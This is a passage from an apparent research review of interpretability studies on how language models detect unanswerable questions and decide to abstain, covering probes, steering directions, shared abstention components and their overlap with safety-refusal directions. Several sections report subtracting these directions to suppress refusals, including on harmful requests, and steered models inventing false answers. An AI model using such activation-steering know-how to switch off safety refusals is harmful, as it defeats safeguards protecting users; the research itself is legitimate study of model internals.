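Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers construct the unanswerable examples, even when the reason the questions are unanswerable stays the same. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of probes on the same SQuAD questions with the same labels. The unanswerable questions came with their unhelpful passages in the first probe's training data and without passages in the second's. On new questions that all had passages, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.947 and the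 second 0.923 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.934 and 0.904 in Gemma 2 9B.

The effect is far too small to explain a fall from 0.995 to about 0.5, but it arose even though the reason the questions were unanswerable had not changed. Heindrich and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained detectors on BoolQ instead of SQuAD. Performance on the other datasets could become considerably worse, although in both BoolQ and SQuAD the task is to judge whether a passage contains the answer.

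### What poor transfer can prove

Two quite different arrangements can produce the same poor transfer. Imagine a hidden state with only two coordinates:

- *Separate signals.* A missing quantity raises the first coordinate, and an unknowable question raises the second. A probe fitted to either kind uses one coordinate and scores about 0.5 on the other kind.
- *A shared signal and a strong cue.* Both kinds raise the first coordinate. The unknowable questions also contain telltale words, which raise the second coordinate much more. A probe fitted to them relies mostly on the second coordinate and does badly on mathematics, even though the first would have worked.

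A probe that transfers poorly to another kind of unanswerable question is not a general detector. The model may still have a general signal that the probe does not use because another feature was easier to use in training.

Ying and colleagues make this argument about truth. Their probes for several kinds of true and false statement scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, and they concluded that a general direction exists. But joint training would also have succeeded if the signals were separate, because a probe can add them together. In their tests, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's performance, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore not use the general direction.

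A more informative test fits a probe to two kinds of unanswerable question and applies it to the third, as Kamiński and colleagues did with the original four datasets. A probe fitted to the mathematics sets and SQuAD reached 0.86 on SelfAware in Gemma 4 12B but only 0.68 in Ministral. Both scores are optimistic because the researchers reported the layer that worked best on SelfAware. Still, the probe wasn't fitted to SelfAware, so it can't have learned that dataset's telltale words. This favours some shared signal, as does Wagner's transfer from SelfAware to questions about invented countries.

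Training a model to decline one kind of unanswerable question can also lead it to decline another, even when a probe does not transfer between them. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 9% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable ones from SUM, with a reward for saying "I don't know", it declined 99%. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematics, so the model may have learned to decline almost any question outside mathematics.

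None of the six datasets tests entity familiarity or names that could refer to more than one thing. KUQ has a category of ambiguous questions, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", but Kamiński and colleagues left it out, along with questions that rest on a false assumption. The transfer results therefore cover three forms of unanswerability, and do not directly show whether any of them shares a signal with unfamiliar names or ambiguous questions.

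The closest evidence on names is mixed. Heindrich and colleagues' probe trained on SQuAD did well on unsolvable equations but badly on invented celebrities. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* found no reliable signal on a set of factual prompts that included questions about non-existent entities, but the set had only ten prompts per model.

### Detecting when a user has said enough

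In a conversation, a request may be unanswerable at first and become answerable as the user adds details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that models become much less reliable when users reveal a task in pieces, even just two. Kamiński and colleagues asked whether a probe could detect when the user had given enough information for the model to answer.

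The researchers built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one detail of a task per turn. The tasks are school mathematics problems, small Python programs, and sentences to write from a list of facts. In one problem, Maria bakes six trays of muffins. In separate turns, the user gives the number of muffins per tray, the price, and the share that Maria donates. The model can work out how much money she raises only when it has all of these details. The researchers labelled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the user had revealed every necessary detail.

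Probes fitted to single questions failed on these turns. In three of the four models tested, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where they had worked best. Their AUROC was higher in the first one or two layers, at 0.77 to 0.85, but partly because of surface cues. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early, typically by one or two turns.

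In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that what a direction represents can depend on the earlier conversation. In Gemma 3 27B, a direction that separated true from false answers at the start of a conversation could rank false answers above true ones by the end. But the reversals affected questions about the conversation's topic, often after role-play, while general science questions stayed mostly in order. Kamiński and colleagues' conversations contain no role-play, so this is at most part of the explanation. In Granite, removing the model's own replies from the conversation raised the single-question probe's best score from 0.79 to 0.83, which suggests that those replies interfere with the probe a little.

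Probes fitted to the conversations themselves scored 0.925 to 0.935, but a turn's relative position in the conversation scored 0.934 by itself, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. The researchers therefore compared only turns with the same number, such as all the third turns. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 over turns two to four, and a word-count classifier that read only the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain information about answerability, but there is no evidence that they contain more of it than the user's words do.

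### Using the detector to decide when to ask

Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether probes could improve replies. On single questions, they used a probe fitted to the other datasets to decide when the model should decline to answer. This raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over ordinary replies in all four models. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary outperformed the probe by 5 to 9 points.

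The threshold was the main problem. In Qwen and Granite, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions, yet it ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Lavi and colleagues' direction had a similar problem when the threshold from SQuAD was applied to MuSiQue.

The researchers ran the conversations with probes fitted to other conversations. Whenever the probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 that information was missing, the model had to ask one clarifying question instead of answering. A simulated user replied with a detail from the script. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

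| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Restating all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Asking when the probe detects a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asking whenever the true label shows a gap | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Asking at random, equally often | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
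| Asking until the user has revealed everything | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

When the probe determined when to ask a question, 74% to 88% of questions came when information was missing, compared with 55% to 58% when the timing was random. The final results were also much better than with random timing. Compared with ordinary replies, however, asking clearly improved results only in Granite and Gemma. It made no clear difference in Ministral and worsened them in Qwen. Restating the user's messages scored higher than using the probe in every model, although the difference was reliable only in Qwen and Granite.

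Better detection would not have helped much, since using the true labels to decide when to ask raised success by at most 8 more points. One reason is that an early answer does little harm. In the muffin problem, the probe correctly made Qwen ask questions on the first two turns, then failed to detect that the donated share was still unknown. Qwen answered $144, then corrected this to $108 when the user mentioned that Maria donates a quarter of the muffins.

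The models also made poor use of the clarifications they received. Even with perfectly timed questions, Qwen did worse than with its ordinary replies. Asking until the user had revealed everything worked better than any other timing, but it requires knowing how many details the user has left. The researchers did not let the word-count classifier decide when to ask. Given its detection scores, it might have timed the questions about as well as the probe, without needing the model's hidden states.

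## Whether the directions share a component that controls abstention

A probe that fails on a new kind of question may have missed a signal that both kinds share. Researchers can look for this signal more directly by computing a direction for each condition, measuring the angle between the directions and steering the model with each. Itai and colleagues did this for ambiguous questions and invented entities, which Kamiński and colleagues had left out.

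### Ambiguous questions and invented entities in one model

Itai and colleagues used another language model, Kimi-K3, to build the minimal pairs. For ambiguity, Kimi-K3 took clear questions and either deleted a qualifier, such as "2006" in the question about *Casino Royale*, or replaced the topic with a name that several well-known things share. For entities, it took real questions and replaced the real name with an invented one of the same type. After automatic checks, 1,199 ambiguity pairs and 767 entity pairs remained. They used 64 pairs of each kind to compute a difference-in-means direction at every layer, and tested the directions on 128 other pairs.

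Itai and colleagues scaled each direction to length one and added or subtracted up to 32 units of it in Qwen3-4B. Using 16 units gave the largest effects without garbling many replies. In the middle layers, adding a direction made the model abstain more often on the kind of question the direction came from, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. Random directions had no clear effect, though the researchers ran that control only once.

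Adding either direction also made the model abstain on the clear questions and the questions about real entities. Lavi and colleagues likewise made models decline questions whose answers were in the passage. These directions can therefore cause abstention even when nothing is wrong with the question.

Across the test questions, subtracting the ambiguity direction also lowered abstention on invented entities, and the unknown-entity direction changed abstention on ambiguous questions. For example, when asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, Qwen replied that Pineworth was not a real nation. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the ambiguity direction, it credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. Of the two directions, only the unknown-entity direction changed how often the model declined harmful requests, a third condition in the study.

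The unknown-entity direction's effect on ambiguous questions may partly result from how the questions and replies were labelled. One "ambiguous" test question asks who edits the *Canberra Times*, which has different answers at different times. Before steering, Qwen declined to answer because it had no real-time data. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the unknown-entity direction, it made up an editor. The refusal concerned missing knowledge and had little to do with ambiguity, which would explain why the direction controlled it. The judge recorded only whether a reply abstained. Counting requests for clarification separately would show whether the direction affects the recognition of ambiguity.

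### What a cosine of 0.163 means

The table gives the cosines between the three directions, each taken from the layer where steering with it worked best. The other columns are calculated from the cosine and the spread of about 0.02 (1/√2560) in cosines between random directions.

| Pair of directions | Cosine | Angle | Multiple of the random spread | Share of squared length along the other direction |
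|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and unknown entity | 0.163 | 81° | 8 | 2.7% |
| Unknown entity and harmful request | 0.190 | 79° | 10 | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity and harmful request | 0.092 | 85° | 5 | 0.8% |

The overlap between the ambiguity and unknown-entity directions is small, but far too large to be due to chance. The component of the ambiguity direction along the unknown-entity direction accounts for only 0.163² = 2.7% of its squared length. The overlap also isn't specific to questions that lack a good answer, since the unknown-entity direction is at least as close to the direction for harmful requests as to the ambiguity direction.

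If both directions instead contain the same third direction and are otherwise perpendicular, that third direction makes up 16.3% of the squared length of each. The cosine alone can't show whether such a direction exists.

Even the smaller overlap could explain why steering for ambiguity affects invented entities. Subtracting 16 units of the ambiguity direction also subtracts 16 × 0.163 = 2.6 units of the unknown-entity direction. Itai and colleagues report noticeable effects even from small amounts of steering, and the smallest amount they tried was 2 units. They could test this explanation by removing the overlapping part from the ambiguity direction and steering with the rest. If Qwen still invented an author for Pineworth's anthem, something other than the overlap would have to be causing the effect.

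The cosine of 0.163 may understate how much the two directions have in common. They come from neighbouring layers, 20 and 19. They were also estimated from only 64 pairs, and the sampling noise in one estimate is unrelated to the noise in the other, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If noise made up half the squared length of each direction, the true cosine would be 0.163 / 0.5 = 0.33. Itai and colleagues don't report how closely two estimates of the same direction agree, so the size of this correction is unknown.

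The noise is probably worse for ambiguity. Itai and colleagues measured the separation between the two classes with a Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class. The ratio rose to 1.15 at layer 23 for unknown entities but showed no notable rise in the middle layers for ambiguity, even though steering worked there. So the ambiguity direction works reasonably well for changing the reply but poorly for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, unlike the single "neurons" of Zhang and colleagues. Itai and colleagues suggest that the pairs differ in only a qualifier or a topic name, which may leave little difference between their hidden states.

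A low cosine doesn't prove that two signals are separate. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors of invented entities in Gemma 2 2B, one from hidden states and one from the model's output vocabulary. Both separated invented entities from real ones almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. This is lower than the cosine between Itai and colleagues' directions for two different conditions, although the comparison is a little unfair because Itai and colleagues computed all their directions in the same way.

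### A leading component of three directions

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a component common to three other conditions: a passage that lacks the needed fact (questions from SQuAD 2.0), a mathematics problem that can't be solved (UMWP), and a question that assumes something false (FalseQA). They extracted the component from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B in three steps.

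1. Compute a difference-in-means direction for each dataset at the last token of the prompt, from about 500 questions.
2. Scale each direction to length one, so that no dataset counts for more than another.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the one direction that comes closest to all three. More exactly, it maximises the sum of the squared cosines with them.

The leading share measures how well that single direction represents the set, by averaging the direction's squared cosines with the three original directions. A share of 100% would mean that the three were identical apart from sign. Lim and colleagues found shares of 55% to 67%, depending on the model, and call the component dominant because its share exceeds half.

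But three completely unrelated directions already give a share of one third. If every pair among three unit vectors has the same cosine c, then:

leading share = (1 + 2c) / 3

The formula comes from adding the vectors. Their sum has squared length 3 + 6c, and its dot product with each vector is 1 + 2c. The squared cosine with each is (1 + 2c)² / (3 + 6c), which simplifies to (1 + 2c) / 3. The last column below is the square root of the share.

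| Cosine between each pair | Leading share | Cosine between the component and each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.58 |
| 0.15 | 43% | 0.66 |
| 0.33 | 55% | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

The shares that Lim and colleagues report thus correspond to an average cosine of about 0.33 to 0.50, which agrees with the pairwise cosines they measured (0.24 to 0.57). The three directions of Itai and colleagues have an average cosine of about 0.15, which would give a leading share of only 43%.

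The same baseline applies to the component's cosine with each dataset's own direction. This cosine was 0.71 to 0.88 for SQuAD 2.0 and FalseQA but 0.60 to 0.78 for UMWP. The lowest UMWP value is barely above the 0.58 expected from unrelated directions, so in at least one model the mathematics problems contribute little to whatever is shared. The decomposition also adds little here, because the component had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the plain average of the three directions.

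Shared wording or format could explain why these cosines are still many times larger than chance. Du and Hu found an example when they compared their direction for impossible problems with one for harmful requests. The average cosine fell from 0.24 to 0.10 after they removed the dimensions along which ordinary answerable prompts vary most. Lim and colleagues did not make this correction for their three datasets.

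The choice of comparison questions can also raise a cosine. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of request that a model might decline. These include requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and most of the others concern safety. Typical cosines in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, but values this high can arise because most of these directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of request and for the harmless prompts are all equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, whether or not the two kinds of request have anything else in common. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each dataset its own answerable questions.

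### Steering along the shared component

Lim and colleagues tested whether the component affects replies, which geometry alone can't show, by adding it to the hidden states at every token. They chose the layer where the three separate directions produced the most abstention on average, then used the smallest strength at which the component reached 95% of its greatest effect at that layer. At both steps, they excluded settings that garbled more than a tenth of the replies. The added vector was 65% as long as a typical hidden state in Llama and Qwen, but only 5% as long in Gemma, whose hidden states are unusually long.

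They tested the component on answerable questions that each model had answered without steering, so abstention began at zero. The table shows how often the models abstained when steered. The second figure in each cell is for a random direction of the same length. TriviaQA was not used to find the component.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | UMWP | FalseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 94% / 4% | 88% / 6% |
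| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% / 1% | 95% / 7% | 92% / 4% | 91% / 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% / 12% | 92% / 10% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 1% |

One direction can therefore make three quite different models abstain on almost any question they would otherwise have answered. The TriviaQA column shows that the effect extends beyond the datasets used to find the component. But all these questions have answers, so the table measures only how well the component produces abstention, not whether it responds to unanswerable questions in ordinary use.

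On unanswerable questions where the models had abstained every time, subtracting the component reduced abstention to 10% in Llama, 22% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma. The random direction lowered it to 64%, 80% and 58%, so any large change to the activations would have caused a good part of the fall. After the component was subtracted, the models still abstained on 26% to 41% of the SQuAD questions with a missing fact, but on only 3% to 9% of the questions with a false premise. If one component controlled abstention under every condition, these rates should be more similar.

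Lim and colleagues also tested the component on 50 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Adding it raised abstention from 0–14% to 88–92%. It had the same effect on ordinary trivia, so this is not evidence of a specific link to ambiguity. Subtracting the component would be more informative, but the models rarely abstained on these questions to begin with, so there was little abstention to remove. The best evidence that the component matters for another condition comes from 50 questions about recent or changing facts. Llama abstained on 44% of them without steering, 48% with the random direction, and none with the component subtracted.

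Lim and colleagues did not include a separate set of invented entities, while Itai and colleagues included one but had no questions with a missing fact. Testing all the conditions in one model and repeating the decomposition would show whether ambiguity and unfamiliar names belong to the same component as missing facts or are only close to it.

### Reasons that the steered models invent

The steered models usually gave reasons rather than just declining, and the reasons were often false. One TriviaQA question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the shared component added, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. Gemma called it a trick question and replied that neither man had children. Qwen answered "no one", giving the reason that Caesar and Antony never had children together.

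The directions from the separate datasets produced different reasons for not answering the same question. Lim and colleagues gave Llama a passage stating that a network called vBNS had installed a fast internet link in 1999, and asked what vBNS installed that year.

- With the SQuAD direction, Llama replied that the text had no information about vBNS installing such links in 1999.
- With the UMWP direction, it called the question too vague and complained that it had no context.
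- With the FalseQA direction, it suspected a trick question about a network that doesn't exist.

The first and third each match the typical fault in the dataset its direction came from, and the second is close to the vaguely worded problems common in UMWP. This is a single example, but it suggests that each direction contains some information about why a question can't be answered, as well as whatever makes the model abstain.

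These replies also weaken one of Itai and colleagues' arguments. They asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, and it confidently answered 1940. After they added the ambiguity direction, it noted in its written reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which one the user meant. Itai and colleagues conclude that steering changed the model's recognition of uncertainty. The model's reason was reasonable in this case, but a model steered into abstaining will apparently write a plausible reason whether or not one exists, so a good reason is weak evidence of recognition. If the ambiguity direction made Qwen describe clear questions as ambiguous, and the unknown-entity direction made it deny knowing famous people, that would be better evidence that the two directions carry different content.

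### Recognising that there is no answer, or moving towards declining

There are two plausible accounts of what the directions share. In one, which resembles the "one signal" arrangement, every condition triggers a common signal that no answer is available, and this leads the model to abstain. In the other, which resembles the "separate detectors, shared decision" arrangement, each condition has its own detector, and the detectors share only a later step that moves the reply towards declining.

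The second account needs no shared recognition to produce cosines as large as those in Lim and colleagues' data. Suppose each condition raises its own coordinate of the hidden state by 1, and a model that is about to decline also raises a common coordinate by 1. If the model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, the averages differ by 0.55 on the common coordinate. Two conditions then have these directions:

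- missing fact: (1, 0, 0.55)
- false premise: (0, 1, 0.55)

When a model declines more often under a condition, the difference-in-means direction for that condition also reflects whether the model declines. The cosine between the two directions here is 0.55² / (1 + 0.55²) = 0.23, close to the lowest value that Lim and colleagues measured. It would be 0.5 if the model declined every unanswerable question and no answerable ones.

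Several results favour the later step. The component causes abstention even on questions whose answers the model knows. It also causes abstention in small talk, where there is hardly anything to recognise. Lim and colleagues found that it raised abstention on 50 conversational openers from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally gave a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?", but under steering it replied that it had no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues think the component may capture a broader tendency to withhold a response.

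Joad and colleagues' steering results support the same conclusion. Adding any of their eleven directions made the models decline more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The form of the reply varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing context. However, most of the directions come from positions at or near the start of the reply, where a shared decision would be easiest to find and any recognition that came before it would be hardest to find.

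Strong steering may also hide differences between directions, because if it makes the model abstain every time, almost any suitable direction will look the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used much weaker steering, limited so that it hardly changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Its direction came from trivia questions that a model had failed to answer in six attempts. Adding it raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The direction seems to strengthen the abstaining side of the competition between answering and abstaining that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

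Qwen's replies fit better with a shared signal that the question has no proper answer than with a shared push to withhold answers. Under Lim and colleagues' component, Qwen abstained without offering an answer on only 28% of questions. On another 60%, it pointed out a fault or expressed doubt but also gave an answer, and 173 of these 180 replies rejected the question's premise. A reply such as "No one" is still an answer, so a simple push to withhold answers shouldn't produce it, but a false signal that the question has no proper answer could. Llama, however, withheld an answer 97% of the time, so the component may do different things in different models.

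Du and Hu found a similar separation with impossible mathematics and code problems. Steering along their direction made models point out that a problem was invalid, but the rate of explicit statements such as "I cannot" rose by at most 5 percentage points in 47 of the 48 settings where they could measure it. Steering evidently doesn't make models more likely to use the language of declining in general.

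Galeone and colleagues' results also suggest that recognizing a problem with a question isn't enough to make Gemma 2 2B decline to answer, and that declining involves a different direction. Adding the hidden-state direction that separated invented entities from real ones made the model decline less often. Their other detector, from the output vocabulary, had a cosine of only 0.12 with a direction that promotes openings such as "No" and "cannot". Rotating the detector 15 degrees towards that direction raised the rate of declining from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding invented facts.

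To separate the two accounts, researchers have to vary the question and the reply independently. Du and Hu partly did this by comparing impossible problems that a model flagged with impossible problems it answered anyway. This gives a direction for flagging while all the problems remain impossible. Its cosine with their recognition direction averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. The two directions therefore share a component, but most of each is not shared. The comparison is imperfect because the problems that a model flags may be those it recognises most strongly.

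The opposite comparison, which keeps only the questions that the model answered, would be more useful here. It could use passages without the fact, invented names and ambiguous questions, each with answerable counterparts. In the numerical example, this selection removes the common coordinate, and the cosine falls from 0.23 to zero. With three conditions, the leading share would fall to about one third if the directions shared only a step towards declining, and would stay well above that if they shared a signal that the question has a problem. Since this signal may be weakest on the questions that a model answers, the researcher should also instruct the model always to guess. Slobodkin and colleagues found that an instruction could greatly change a model's replies while hardly changing what a probe could read, so the signal might well remain.

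Researchers could also test this with steering, by asking the model whether a passage contains an answer instead of asking for the answer. Suppose a passage gives a bridge's cost, and the model must reply yes or no to "Does the passage give the cost?" Neither reply is an abstention. If the component represents a missing answer, adding it should change the reply from "yes" to "no". It should also change "no" to "yes" when the question is whether the cost is missing. If the component only promotes declining, the model should avoid both questions or answer them as before.

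A last test would use a method Che and Li call downstream rescue to check whether the separate signals act through the shared component. They change a signal in an early layer so that the model abstains less often, then restore a direction in a later layer to its normal value and measure how much of the abstention returns. In their tests of name familiarity, restoring a direction at layer 15 recovered 26% of the lost abstention in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Gemma 2 2B. Both times they restored the direction only at the last token of the name. A test of the shared component could remove the ambiguity signal and, in a separate run, the unknown-entity signal, each time restoring the shared component at the end of the prompt. If abstention returned in both runs, that would suggest both signals affect it through the shared component.

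## Whether declining for lack of knowledge differs inside the model from declining for safety

Lim and colleagues' shared component makes models abstain on almost any question, but it might be part of declining for any reason. Safety refusals can be used to test this, because a model can often answer the harmful requests it declines. If the component also appears in safety refusals, it isn't specific to being unable to answer.

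### Matched questions for both kinds of declining

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts to compare the two. Each set has a question about something invented or unverifiable, a similar question that is unsafe or invades someone's privacy, and an answerable control for each. In one example, all four ask how to find a phone number:

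| | Question to decline | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbour | The management office of the user's building |

Son and colleagues used language models to write and check the prompts, which cover 20 topics. They kept a set of prompts only if all six of their models declined both problem questions and answered both controls. Three of the models were chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were versions of the same models that they had trained further, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests.

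For each kind of declining, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of the prompt. They also trained probes on one kind and tested them on the other. The table gives results at the layer where the two directions were most similar, which was a quarter to halfway through the network.

| | Cosine between directions | Safety probe on knowledge questions | Knowledge probe on safety questions |
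|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama, trained further | 0.745 | 85.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen, trained further | 0.750 | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma, trained further | 0.699 | 86.3% | 59.5% |

The extra training slightly lowered the cosine in each family, so it did not create the overlap. Two newer models that were not used to choose the prompts had similar cosines of 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma 3 12B).

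Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence, because it follows from the cosine c:

projection onto the halfway direction = √((1 + c) / 2)

A cosine of 0.699 gives 0.92, and 0.794 gives 0.95. Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

A separate, more informative test used a probe to distinguish declined questions about invented things from matched questions that were unsafe. Its AUROC was only about 0.11 higher than that of the same probe with shuffled labels, so the hidden states differ only modestly between the two kinds of question.

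Some of the overlap may come from surface cues. In the example, both controls replace a person with an institution or office, and the instructions for writing controls suggested public institutions for both kinds. Both directions could therefore partly reflect the difference between people and institutions, which is unrelated to declining.

Son and colleagues argue that shared wording doesn't explain the overlap, because the hidden states for the two declined questions were less alike than those for the two controls. But if both controls name public institutions, their hidden states should be more alike anyway.

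The knowledge questions also come from sensitive topics, including personal data, forged documents and cybersecurity. A model might decline to look up a fictional character's phone number because the question resembles a request for private information. The final filter checked whether each model declined, but not why, so some refusals of the knowledge questions may have been for safety.

### Why probes transfer better from safety to knowledge

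The safety probe was 82% to 86% accurate on safety questions and did about as well on knowledge questions. The knowledge probe was 95% to 96% accurate on knowledge questions but not much better than guessing on safety questions. The same asymmetry appeared when Son and colleagues reversed the order of the extra training, and in Qwen3.5-9B on 125 other matched examples.

Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while abstention for lack of knowledge relies more on signals specific to it. However, the knowledge questions may simply contain an easier cue. Many of them name something invented, so a probe can do well by detecting unfamiliar names, which doesn't help with questions about real people. The safety questions lack that cue, so a probe fitted to them must use something else. Kamiński and colleagues' SelfAware probes may have failed on mathematics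 for a similar reason.

These accuracies also depend on the original threshold, which could account for part of the knowledge probe's poor transfer.

### Whether a model commits to declining before it specifies why

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining through the shared component, and that later layers then specify the reason. Their main evidence for the second step comes from the part of the last layer's knowledge direction that lies outside the common direction. They measured how far each kind of question moved the hidden state along this part, compared with its control. The movement was near zero through most of the network, but in the final layers knowledge and safety questions moved the hidden state in opposite directions.

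Part of this result follows from the calculation. When two directions of equal length lie on either side of a halfway direction, their remainders are exact opposites, so the two kinds of question had to move the hidden state in opposite directions at the last layer. Hidden states also tend to grow as layers add to them. Son and colleagues did not correct for this growth, so a constant relative difference could look much larger near the last layer. When they did scale the directions to length one, each remainder already had a length of 0.32 to 0.39 at the layer where the directions were most similar.

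They also converted the last layer's directions into words for the further-trained Llama. The common direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions had "presently" at the knowledge end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the safety end. This is good evidence that the last layer contains information about the reason for declining. But the model is about to write its reply by the last layer, so the result doesn't show when that information first appeared.

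The location of the attention heads gives mixed support for the proposed order. If commitment comes first, the heads that contribute most to the common direction should be early in the network in all three models. In Gemma they are spread across early and middle layers, but in the further-trained Llama and Qwen they are in the last fifth of the network.

The behavioural experiments don't test the order. Son and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states on control questions, at the layer where the directions were most similar. This made the further-trained Llama decline much more often, Qwen moderately more often and Gemma slightly more often. They did not test whether removing a direction stopped the models from declining.

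They illustrate a change in the stated reason with only one pair of questions. Adding the knowledge remainder produced replies about uncertainty, and adding the safety remainder produced replies about safety. Because they made these additions in the first half of the network, the example suggests that a signal can influence the stated reason well before the final layers.

Joad and colleagues tested the effect on stated reasons more thoroughly, applying each of their eleven directions to 25 harmful requests that the model already declined. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction derived from requests beyond the model's abilities made every refusal cite the model's limitations. The direction derived from incomplete requests made 76% of refusals describe the request as unclear, while most safety directions mainly produced safety reasons. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where two of the non-safety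 directions produced safety reasons more often than any other kind. Joad and colleagues steered in the middle layers, so signals outside the final layers can also affect the stated reason.

The proposed order could be tested directly by blocking the late signals for the reason and checking whether the model still declines but gives a vague or wrong explanation. A model must also detect some problem before it can commit to declining because of it. In Claude, the features for recognising a name act on the features for declining. Son and colleagues read only the last token, so they could have missed similar detection at the name itself. Their account may therefore describe how a model declines and words its reply after it has detected a problem.

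### Why other studies find less overlap

Most other comparisons find directions that are much further apart. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and at one layer in each of two other models. The table shows its cosines alongside those from other studies.

| Study | Compared with safety refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Questions about invented or unverifiable things | 0.70 to 0.79 |
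| Lim and colleagues | Component shared by three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics and code problems | 0.24 on average |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented entities | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Aaliyan, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B | The same | 0.12 and −0.04 |

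The values may be high because Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models declined. Both of their directions compare declined prompts with answered ones, so both may include the act of declining as well as its cause. Itai and colleagues did not select prompts by how the model replied, so their directions may contain less of that shared behaviour. Nobody has tested this interpretation by recomputing the directions with and without the selection.

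A simple calculation suggests that the selection can't explain the whole gap. Take again a hidden state with one coordinate for each cause and a common one, which declining raises by a. If a model declines every problem question and no controls, the two directions are:

- knowledge: (1, 0, a)
- safety: (0, 1, a)

The cosine between the two directions is a² / (1 + a²), which is 0.75 when a is 1.73. Aaliyan's Llama model declined 82% of the questions it lacked the knowledge to answer and 98% of the harmful requests. If a is still 1.73 and the model answered all the controls, the directions would be (1, 0, 1.42) and (0, 1, 1.70). Their cosine would be about 0.70, far above 0.18, the highest value Aaliyan found.

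Joad and colleagues' results also count against selection as the full explanation. They also used prompts the models had declined, but the directions they found were typically less alike than Son and colleagues' two, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities formed another. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind of request usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

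Du and Hu's direction for flagging impossible problems had a cosine of only 0.08 with the safety direction, even though it also depends on the model's behaviour. But the models almost never refused these problems outright, so the direction may represent pointing out an error and have little to do with declining.

Son and colleagues' closely matched prompts are probably another reason for their high cosines. Matching removes topic differences that would push the directions apart, but it also introduces the shared cues in their controls and the sensitive topics in their knowledge questions. It would be useful to recompute the directions using questions about invented entities in harmless topics, such as who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, and controls that keep a person as a person.

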